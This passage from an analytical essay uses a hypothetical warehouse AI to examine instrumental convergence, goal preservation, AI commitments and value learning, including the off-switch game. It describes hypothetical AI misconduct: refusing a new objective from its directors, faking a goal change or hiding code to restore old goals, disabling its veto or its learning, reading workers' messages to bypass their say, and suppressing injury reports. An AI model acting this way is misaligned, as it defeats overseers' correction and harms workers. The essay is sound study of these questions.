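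He also shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. He replaces the single Off state with a network of harmless states, called Dreamland, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland has five connected states and the running warehouse has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland under five-eighths of the reassignments, and a patient agent usually goes there. It seems right that a sensible agent would treat the five states as one, but that implies the number of states was a poor guide to where the agent would go.

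These are good reasons not to use the theorem to predict how a system will behave when nobody knows its goals. The warehouse system is different because the company wrote its goal down. If the warehouse would ship less with the system off, being off scores lower, however many states a modeller divides "off" into. If a newer system would ship more, letting the company switch to it scores higher on the same objective.

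### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires and treated them as a random draw. In a one-off choice between two options, we could predict nothing, because she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her a fortune. With more options, or with several choices in a row, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping her present desires.

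Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The prospect of more choices later can even lead Sia to risk death. Sia may well play Russian roulette if surviving it leads to another choice and the safe option ends the game. These findings count against Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that building a superintelligence leads by default to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.

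Of all the means on Bostrom's list, Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible. Suppose an agent, Sia, will later choose between a and b. If she first changes her desires, she will choose a. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she likes better. There are three possible results: a with changed desires, a with her old desires, and b with her old desires. If her liking for each is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. Changing is the better choice only if the first is her favourite, so she keeps her desires with a probability of two-thirds. If she cares only about getting a or b, and not about what she desires at the time, she can never gain by changing. The warehouse system is in that position because its objective covers net output and does not cover its own goals, so the argument gives no support to the hope that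 it will take up new values.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes and probabilities of outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Staying alive and gaining free information roughly fit this description. Most real choices don't, because they open some possibilities and close others.

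He proves that no complete ranking by power could predict such choices. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, because its chance of a perfect outcome is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the second, because its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So nobody can say which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

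The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It is much weaker when the agent has many rivals, because grabbing power is then risky and takes resources. A warehouse chain is in the second situation, since it has to deal with competitors, customers and courts. Tarsney's argument therefore gives the town some reason to doubt that the system will try to take it over, but no reason to expect the system to start caring about it, because his model assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change.

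### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad's broader complaint is that writers on this subject conflate claims of very different strength. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals doesn't show that they will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Gallow similarly argues that becoming a billionaire would be useful but isn't worth the time it would take.

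Gallow's reason would apply to the warehouse system, which won't pursue resources when the losses would outweigh the gains. Thorstad's reason wouldn't apply, because he leaves the bank alone out of concern for several values and the system has only one. Only the expected losses from a robbery, in fines and customers, would hold the system back. Thorstad's example is a reason to expect restraint from an agent that already cares about other people, but it doesn't explain how an agent that doesn't care could start to.

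The warehouse AI could cancel the packers' safety programme once it no longer pays for itself, without seeking power or causing a catastrophe. A reader could therefore agree with Thorstad about human extinction and still agree with the sceptics that the AI's care for the packers is conditional.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will be so single-minded. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The answer was that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act. If the answer is a fair guide, though, the model interpreted a narrow instruction using values it already had.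 That would be good for the packers if a language-model agent ran the warehouse, but we can infer little from it about a planner that starts with no such values.

The disagreement is sharpest over moral learning. Thorstad expects that a superintelligence with far from perfect moral training could still reliably conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. Perhaps it could, but the conclusion will change its behaviour only if it is already disposed to act on moral conclusions. In a system with a fixed objective of net output, the belief that an action is wrong affects the plan only if the action would reduce that output.

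### Whether intelligence can do without values

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the argument's basic premise by claiming that intelligence and values are inseparable, at least in living things and large language models. Animals evolved to notice what matters to their survival and to ignore most of the rest. Any intelligent system has to be similarly selective because it can't examine everything that might turn out to be relevant, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe, and real life has no fixed list of moves. Values pick out the few possibilities that deserve attention. Language models learn their values from human writing, which is why, according to the paper, a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest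 using people as raw material.

Unlike the other objections, this one bears directly on the hope that a capable system would have broader values. If the objection is right, a system clever enough to run the whole chain would have had to learn from people what matters, and would have acquired some decency as it became competent.

A capable system needs some way to ignore most possibilities. Chess programs, which beat every human player, do this by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win. The paper defines values as systematic preferences, so these estimates count as values, but they serve only winning. A warehouse system could learn in the same way to attend to errors on the late shift and ignore fumes blowing over the town. The paper also argues that no system could list and remove every obstacle to its goal, from termites to meteorites. But the warehouse system doesn't need a full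 list to justify the robots, because one likely strike is enough.

Language models are a more hopeful case, since most of the people whose writing they learn from condemn murder and theft. Values learned from that writing could rule out feeding workers into a machine, which would be a bizarre suggestion. But they could still allow cancelling a safety programme that no longer pays for itself, because managers propose that every year. Later training can also shift these values, as it did in the insecure-code experiments.

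The paper concedes that forcing a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes and make it less flexible and less creative. It advises against building such a system, but that doesn't help people who already work for one. It also observes that developers select AI systems for being useful to their users, but in the warehouse the user is the company, not the packers.

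If a language-model agent looked after the packers because of what it had learned from human writing, it would have been inclined to do so before the consultant arrived. The staff turnover figures might give it a further reason, or an argument to put to the directors, but they would not be the source of its concern.

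## How a means can become an end

The warehouse system refused the directors' new objective because accepting it would have cost $2.5 million a year in net output. But suppose the packers know how to fix most of the faults that will stop the new robots. They will share this knowledge only with a system that really cares whether they get hurt, because they expect any other system to abandon them once it has their help. If their help adds $4 million a year, accepting the new objective yields $51.5 million and refusing it still yields $50 million, so by the standard of its present goal, the system should now change that goal.

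Sceptics accept that there are exceptions to goal preservation, the tendency of a system to keep its existing goals. In one such case, a system built to maximise output could decide to care about people for their own sake, and would then do so even if it no longer expected this to raise output. The same change might also happen without any decision, if a system learned to look after people because this raised output and then continued out of habit.

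### Changing a goal on purpose

A promise to the packers is hardest to believe just before a site closes, when the company has no future business with them to lose. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) deals with one-off bargains of this kind. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks its promise as soon as it would gain by doing so. A *constrained maximiser* is disposed to keep agreements with others who are similarly disposed, even when it would gain by cheating. Gauthier argues that acquiring this disposition is in one's own interest. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier's reasoning is that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so others will exclude known cheats from profitable agreements.

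How translucent must the system be? In the earlier example, the company earned 3 from honest cooperation, 5 from breaking its promise and 1 if the packers didn't help. Now there is only one round. The packers judge the system's disposition correctly with probability p, and they help if they think it trustworthy. Its expected earnings are:

Trustworthy: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Untrustworthy: 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

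Being trustworthy earns more than being a cheat if p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.9, it earns 2.8, compared with 1.4 for a cheat. If the packers can only guess, p is 0.5 and a cheat earns 3, compared with 2 for being trustworthy.

Parfit objects that this shows, at most, that the disposition is useful while people are negotiating. Once the packers have handed over their ideas, the system would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to break its promise. He concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Even without settling what counts as rational, the packers need to know whether the system can lose the disposition after they have helped.

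That depends partly on what the disposition is. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of it in Gauthier's book. It could be a mechanism, such as a compulsion or a strong habit, that forces the agent to keep its word against its own preferences, or it could be a new preference for keeping its word, strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. MacIntosh favours the second account. For the packers, this resembles the difference between a rule requiring a safety programme and a system that cares about injuries. A system under a mechanism would still prefer the extra output, so it would have reason to look for a way around the mechanism, just as it would buy the $20,000 online course to satisfy the rule. The new preference would remove that reason.

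*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) notes that Gauthier never specifies how people would give themselves such a disposition. This might be easier for software, since a program with a written utility function could rewrite it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that does this. It cares only about making paperclips, and once it reaches human-level intelligence it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to give weight to their welfare, but it would break that promise as soon as it no longer feared them, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires. Later it gives a third of the weight each to paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing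 of humanity, and makes its code easier for people to read. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

In this story people need bargaining power when the AI changes its goal, but not afterwards. None of the optimist's earlier arguments offered them that. Miller and his co-authors say that an AI would usually make such a change only if it expected to do better by its old utility function, cared how others would treat it, and had a utility function that others could at least partly observe. The packers must therefore be able to read the system's goal and have something to offer, and the change must be hard to undo.

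The AI's goal is hard to read because the AI would do better still by faking the change. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and they expect some pressure towards openness. If everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, not doing so looks suspicious, like refusing a truth spell before a trial. But being unable to lie can also harm an AI. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is as likely to be weak as strong. If it can't lie, attackers can infer weakness from its silence, so they destroy the castle half the time. If it can lie, nobody believes it, and attackers raid the surrounding fields every time, which does much less damage. Similarly, a warehouse system that couldn't lie about its automation plans might be unable to keep them secret, because the packers would notice when it declined to answer.

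Even a real change might not last. The AI could hide a virus that later restores its old goal, and in the story the reformed AI uses a lot of computing power searching for one. It might also agree to further changes. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser now hates the thing it was built to make, although it had good reason for each step. A warehouse system that weighed both output and injuries could give up its concern for injuries in a similar deal, unless the first change also made it refuse such deals.

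The need to have something to offer is the most awkward of these conditions, because a permanent change has a permanent cost. The new objective costs $2.5 million a year for as long as the system runs, while the packers' help brings in $4 million a year only for as long as the robots need it. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the cost is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.95) = $50 million today. The value of N years of help is:

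4 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ)/(1 − 0.95)

This first exceeds $50 million when N is 20. If the robots will need no help after ten years, the packers' knowledge is worth only about $32 million, and the system keeps its old goal. The better it foresees automation, the less likely it is to make a commitment that would protect people afterwards. Miller and colleagues accept that, in the limiting case, an AI far more powerful than any other agent has no reason to change its goal.

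Gauthier's constrained maximiser offers even less protection. In a passage MacIntosh quotes, it cooperates "when she may actually expect to benefit". It would keep its word to a packer who had helped, but would have no reason to make an agreement with one who had nothing left to contribute.

### Habits that outlive their reasons

People often come to value a means for its own sake without deciding to. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill uses money as an example. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. But they associate it so strongly with everything else they want that some keep wanting more of it while losing interest in spending it. Mill thought virtue could become an end in the same way. People first value it because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and later they may love it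 for itself.

Mill also held that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness, so he described these acquired ends as parts of happiness. In his chapter *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill's observation that the will can become independent of desire matters more here than that dispute. A person of settled virtue may keep acting well purely out of habit, even after it has stopped being pleasant. If so, a means can outlast its original purpose without anyone enjoying it, which makes the idea easier to apply to a machine.

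In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) called a motive *functionally autonomous* when it grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. Allport also cites experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often repeated it when full, and rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. In industrial studies, workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

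Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and some of the habits may have faded soon afterwards. Allport also accepted that not every means becomes an end. The psychologist William McDougall had objected that people perfect walking and dressing without coming to do them for their own sake. Allport replied that a skill or interest drives people only while it is incomplete, and that a perfected routine becomes a mere tool again. By that standard, a supervisor might come to care about protecting people, which is never finished, but is unlikely to value filling in the safety checklist for its own sake.

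A trained network could acquire something similar for the simpler reason that a stored rule can take less computation than a forecast. The planner works out each week whether safety increases output. But if a network trains only on sites where well-rested staff ship more, "keep workers safe" may give it the right answer without any estimate of resignations. Marklund and colleagues mention that evolutionary biologists use this kind of shortcut to explain why animals seem to have a built-in desire for food and play, which serve reproduction only indirectly. A network with such a rule would keep the safety programme after automation, because the rule doesn't depend on resignations.

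The habit wouldn't necessarily fade as a rat's might, because a network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. If the company retrained the network on data from the automated sites, dropping the programme would score $30,000 a year higher, so training would push against the habit. But $30,000 is only 0.06% of the chain's $50 million net output, so the push could be weak, and the packers might keep their programme for years because nobody had noticed its cost.

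Some AI safety researchers think that values in general grow this way, and compare them with genes. Genes for chlorophyll evolved early, and so many later genes depend on them that evolution can hardly replace them, though they were never the plant's purpose. Similarly, people begin with a few early aims and find strategies that serve them. They then build further strategies on those, until the older ones have *crystallised* and become very hard to remove. If the warehouse system's shift patterns, hiring and floor layouts all assumed rested staff, that assumption would be hard to drop without disrupting everything else. A separately budgeted safety programme would be much easier to cut.

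Critics of this view point out that many people never come to love their jobs, however long they do them. They also doubt that an agent should welcome a means becoming an end. The founders of a growing organisation, for example, may find that their employees' priorities have displaced their own, which they would have prevented if they could. A planner that checks every subgoal against a fixed objective does prevent this kind of displacement. It is therefore more plausible that care for workers would become an end in itself in a trained network than in such a planner.

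### Means and ends in language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models value means differently from ends. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. To study how models value means, they wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. One start might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 to a model and the bad one 0, a model that values the starts only as means should value them at 7 and 2.

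Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made a promotion less likely. They conclude that language models value some outcomes as means to others.

But the good fit has two possible explanations. A model might prefer hard work because it infers where hard work leads, or because it has absorbed from human writing the idea that hard work is good. Ordinarily, both would produce the same ranking. To distinguish them, a tester could tell the model that hard work no longer leads to promotion and see whether it still prefers hard work. The arrival of automation tests the warehouse system in a similar way.

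Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity. In larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted to the model's answers. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want to read a system's goal, but predicting answers to a questionnaire is much easier than detecting a hidden plan to switch back.

Later tests cast doubt on how orderly these preferences are. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned in *Incoherent Values?* that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 statements, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of comparisons showed no drop in preference as the statement improved. The best configuration reached 80.1%. Larger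 versions of GPT-5.4 were not consistently more coherent than smaller ones, although letting them reason first helped. The standard is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure, and most comparisons showed a clear upward trend. The models were least coherent on personal freedom and religion, and most coherent on life and species. Personal freedom is close to what many people mean by dignity, so a model might value keeping workers alive more consistently than respecting their choices.

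The weight a model gives an outcome can also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad ranking of outcomes held up, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could determine whether a system keeps the safety programme. After automation, the programme costs $100,000, saves $70,000 in turnover and prevents five injuries. A system that counts each injury as $10,000 values the programme at $120,000 and keeps it. If the same system divided its figure for each injury by 2.47 when writing a budget report, it would value the programme at about $90,000 and drop it. Neither of these later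 studies tested whether a means had become an end, but they suggest that an end acquired in one setting might carry much less weight in another.

### Getting stuck on the means

Even if a means becomes a lasting end, the results can be terrible. In the three-state model from Marklund and colleagues, a mistaken reward for the intermediate state keeps the agent there forever, so it never goes on to the goal. The mistake can be very small. For example, if the goal gives a reward of 100, the intermediate state gives −1, and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common waiting state at each step, then a full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

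If the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's value, the full trip earns about 1.03 per step by their measure, while staying put earns 5. Even a reward of 1, which is 1% of the goal's value, would cause the same problem. With a reward of x for the intermediate state, staying put is better whenever x > (x + 100)/102, which means any x above about 0.99.

The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat but worth little in itself. Marklund and his co-authors describe an experiment in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for getting close to the key, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsive habits. It learns to value short spells of self-control, which are a step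 towards recovery, and keeps its patients repeating them without ever recovering.

Such mistakes arise easily when a system learns its reward from human choices. A manager might prefer a warehouse that is running safety training to one that isn't, because they expect fewer injuries later. A common method of reward learning assumes that the manager values the training itself. Marklund and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, this method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward.

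In their model, though, the losers are the people whose goal the reward was supposed to express. If the warehouse system came to value the packers' safety for its own sake, the company would lose $30,000 a year and the packers would gain. The packers have more reason to worry that the system would instead come to value something that only coincided with safety in training, such as a low number of reported injuries. It could keep that number low by discouraging people from reporting injuries.

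### Money and control as ends

Neither route guarantees that the means that becomes an end will be benign. Besides virtue, Mill gave money, power and fame as examples, and he observed that the love of these often makes people harmful to others.

His explanation suggests that an AI would be less likely to come to value welfare for its own sake than control. Money and power become ends because they help with almost everything else people want, so the association is unusually strong. Larger budgets and wider permissions would help an AI with nearly all the tasks it was trained on, whereas worker safety would help only where the work depended on people. If repetition turns a means into a habit, the AI would practise seeking control far more often than caring for people. A system that had learned to value control for its own sake might keep it even when giving it up would increase output.

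Evidence from language models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the ratings with the models' preferences. Models of all sizes moderately favoured power that didn't involve force. Larger models were generally averse to power gained by force, though some were not. Human disapproval of violence seems to have influenced the models, but their preference for other kinds of power is what we would expect if the objection is right. The correlation doesn't show whether the models value power as a means or as an end.

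An AI that deliberately changes its goal is more selective about the new one, because it makes the change to please someone. No packer would ask the system to love control. But an AI that wants to bargain well also has reason to make itself stubborn. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents split $100, and one that would hate to receive less than $80 will usually get that much. Parfit makes a similar point about threats. On a desert island, someone known to carry out threats can use a bomb to enslave a neighbour. If many AIs are competing to survive, Miller and his co-authors expect each to give up almost all of its original goal to influence the others. The packers would then benefit only if the other AIs cared how their partners treated people.

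The company has more influence over what the system learns by habit, because it chooses the training cases. If rested staff ship more at every simulated site, training can't distinguish a system that values safety from one that values only output. To make safety the habit that lasts, the company would have to include sites where safety loses money and give the system a high score for protecting people there. It would then be training the system for something other than net output.

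## The case for making efficiency serve human ends instead

A company that rewards its system for protecting people even at a loss no longer treats net output as the only thing that matters. Some AI researchers think it should go further, making human ends the system's goal and letting it pursue efficiency as far as that helps. On this view, people want efficient warehouses for the goods, wages and spare time they provide, so the company was wrong to make efficiency the goal and hope that those ends would follow.

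Making efficiency serve human ends is difficult because nobody can write those ends down in full. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal to build a machine that recognises happiness in faces and voices and then produces as much of it as possible. The machine would do best by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap dolls that look happy. If its designers required real people, it could drug those people, and if they banned drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each new rule blocks one route, but the machine still maximises the signs of happiness it was built to recognise. In *value learning*, designers try to avoid the need for a full list of human ends by building a system that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from evidence.

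### Two ways to study what people want

The warehouse system already monitors its packers closely. If they say that a bad back ruins their evenings and their children's weekends, it will predict that they are likely to resign. A value learner would treat the same complaint as evidence about what it should be doing.

An AI built to maximise efficiency does not start serving human ends just because it understands people better. Soares points out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but don't conclude from this that contraception is wrong.

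Dewey proposed a decision rule for value learners in 2011, which *Value learners & wireheading* explains in plain words. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability, which it revises as it observes and acts. To choose an action, it considers every course that events might take (h), and it scores each course by the utility functions it would then believe in:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

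After automation, the safety programme loses $30,000 a year but prevents five injuries. Suppose the system has two candidate objectives. One counts only net output, and the other also counts each injury as a loss of $20,000. The programme scores −$30,000 on the first and +$70,000 on the second. If the system gives the second objective a probability of 0.2, the programme is worth −$10,000 on average, and the system drops it. If the packers' account of their injuries raises that probability to 0.5, the programme is worth +$20,000, and the system keeps it. Evidence can therefore change what this system is trying to achieve, whereas the consultant's ten years of figures could change only the narrow optimiser's forecasts.

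The system can do so only because its designers included the second candidate and told it to count what packers say as evidence for that candidate. A learner whose candidates all measured output in different ways could listen to the packers indefinitely without coming to care about their backs.

Stuart Russell made the best-known case for this approach in his book *Human Compatible*. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out three principles that match his. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The first principle is a fixed terminal goal. Systems tend to preserve their goals, which would work in people's favour here because the system would have reason to resist anyone who tried to make it indifferent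 to people.

### A game with one set of payoffs

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches someone act and infers what reward they seem to be pursuing. Used on its own, this method has two faults. A robot that watches people in the morning could learn to get coffee for itself, when its owners only want it to make some for them. The robot also has to learn only by watching, and people who make coffee efficiently are poor teachers of how to make it.

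The model is a game between a human and a robot. Both can see the state of the world, s, but only the human knows θ, one or more numbers that describe what the human wants. At each step both choose an action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_human, a_robot; θ), so the robot does well only if the human does. The human needs no separate reward for teaching, nor does the robot for asking questions, because both activities raise the shared reward.

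In one of their examples, θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed the human was doing this, and had no prior information about θ, would place θ somewhere between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to this human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one paperclip and one staple. That pair is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, but a robot that interprets the choice as teaching can infer from it that the preference is nearly even.

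Packers have the same reason to teach the system. If it only watches, it could mistake someone who takes every night shift to pay the rent for someone who enjoys working nights. If packers know the system is learning from them, they can turn down a shift to show that they dislike nights, or just say so, and the system can ask them.

The model is not yet ready for practical use. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster way to solve such games and tests it on a task where a human and a robot cook together, but describes real-world value alignment as still far off. Companies that train language models on human ratings usually use a simpler method. They fit a single score to the ratings and train the language model to raise it, so the training doesn't teach the model to treat the score as a guess that people could correct.

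### Why a value learner accepts a veto

People most need to be able to correct a system when it is about to do something they would hate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let people switch it off.

Suppose the warehouse system is now a value learner, and it is considering a move to four ten-hour days a week. If the packers would love the extra day off, the plan is worth +10 to them. If the long shifts would exhaust them, it is worth −20. The system gives the first possibility a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the packers veto it. For now, assume that the packers know which case is true and veto the plan only if it would harm them:

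Go ahead: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Switch off: 0

Propose and wait: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting beats the next best choice by 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general formula for this advantage, which they call Δ. With U for the value of the plan to the human:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is the good the robot would miss by switching off, here 7. The second is the harm it would risk by going ahead, here 6. Neither can be negative, so a robot is never worse off for consulting a human who chooses rationally. It gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

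If the system is instead certain that the plan is worth 10, it gets 10 whether it goes ahead or asks, so it gains nothing from the veto. If there is a 5% chance that the packers will reject a good plan by mistake, asking brings in only 9.5 on average, and the system has a reason to disable the veto. The narrow optimiser is in nearly the same position. It might consult the packers about facts, such as whether the loading dock floods, because their answers improve its forecasts, but it has no reason to ask them what the plan is for. If they veto a plan that would raise net output, they only lower the optimiser's score.

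Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent that can't learn more about its objective can treat a plan worth either +10 or −20 as worth its expected value, 1, and act as if it were certain. The veto matters because it gives the robot information about whether the plan is good. If the switch were instead triggered by lightning, which was as likely to strike under a good plan as under a bad one, the robot would do at least as well by ignoring the switch and choosing for itself.

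### How deference runs out

The packers in that calculation never made a mistake. Suppose instead that they give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1, the value of going ahead, as long as e is below 6/13 (about 46%), so an uncertain system should listen even to people who are often wrong.

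But the AI is supposed to learn, and after a few years of watching the packers it might be 98% sure that they would like the plan. Going ahead is now worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, where e is the packers' error rate, so their veto is useful only if they are wrong less than about 4% of the time. Packers who are wrong 5% of the time would lose their veto, even though their judgement is no worse than before.

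Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π̇] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π̇ is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's good sense. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. When the first term shrinks enough, Δ turns negative and the robot stops asking. They think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The system might come to treat the packers, who are adults, in much the same way if it estimated that its own judgement was good enough.

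Researchers still disagree about how to represent human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises one earlier version of the model for treating an irrational human as someone trying to minimise their own utility, which describes hardly anyone. The paper recasts the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has to infer what the other knows from the other's actions.

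The obvious remedy is to build a system that stays unsure of itself, but a robot that exaggerates its own uncertainty makes worse choices. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Making it more willing to wait reduced that value, especially when it had more options to choose from. A company competing with other warehouses would notice this loss.

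They also name an important limitation. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A real system might have others. It could ignore the packers' veto, read their messages to one another, work out whether they would like ten-hour days, and decide for itself. If it judged their preferences correctly, it would earn the full 7 without giving them any say.

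### What choices leave open

All of this assumes that the system can infer what people want from how they behave. Suppose a packer lifts heavy boxes by hand every day, although there is a hoist a few steps away. The packer may prefer finishing early to having a sound back at sixty, or may badly want a sound back but give too little thought to distant risks. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the system should leave the packer alone in the first and probably move the hoist closer in the second.

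Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of watching settles such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and foolishness. Observers see only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. At least three absurd explanations always fit perfectly:

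- The packer wants nothing, and would behave like this whatever the reward.
- The packer wants to do exactly what the packer does, at every moment, and does it.
- The packer wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst available action.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest one makes the problem worse. The absurd explanations are among the shortest because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's biases is long. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in any realistic account also produces an account with the opposite values that is hardly any longer.

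So the designers have to add assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, and they can't derive these from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how people judge one another, since people often agree about who is acting foolishly. The result is therefore less bleak in practice than it sounds, because a language model has been trained on countless such judgements and would readily predict that the packer doesn't want a bad back. But somebody must still decide that such judgements should guide the system, and whose to use. Choosing operations managers' judgements would produce a rather different system from choosing physiotherapists'.

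### Who steers the lesson

A system that learns its goal while acting on it can influence what it learns. The most direct way, which Soares describes, is to remove the part of itself that learns. A system might do this if it had mistakenly learned that few injury reports are good in themselves and foresaw that further lessons would correct this, because by its current values the correction would make things worse. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analyses when an agent's current values give it a motive to interfere with its learning in this way, and describes an "indifferent" agent without that motive.

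Russell's first principle seems to offer a solution, because a system that treats its current ratings as a guess about what people want should accept a better guess. Whether it does depends on the rule it uses to infer values from evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily that rule can go wrong.

In one example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with the goal of becoming a banker will score 10, and a child with the goal of becoming a doctor will score 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only tells the child what the goal is. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and will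 ask the mother to get the higher score.

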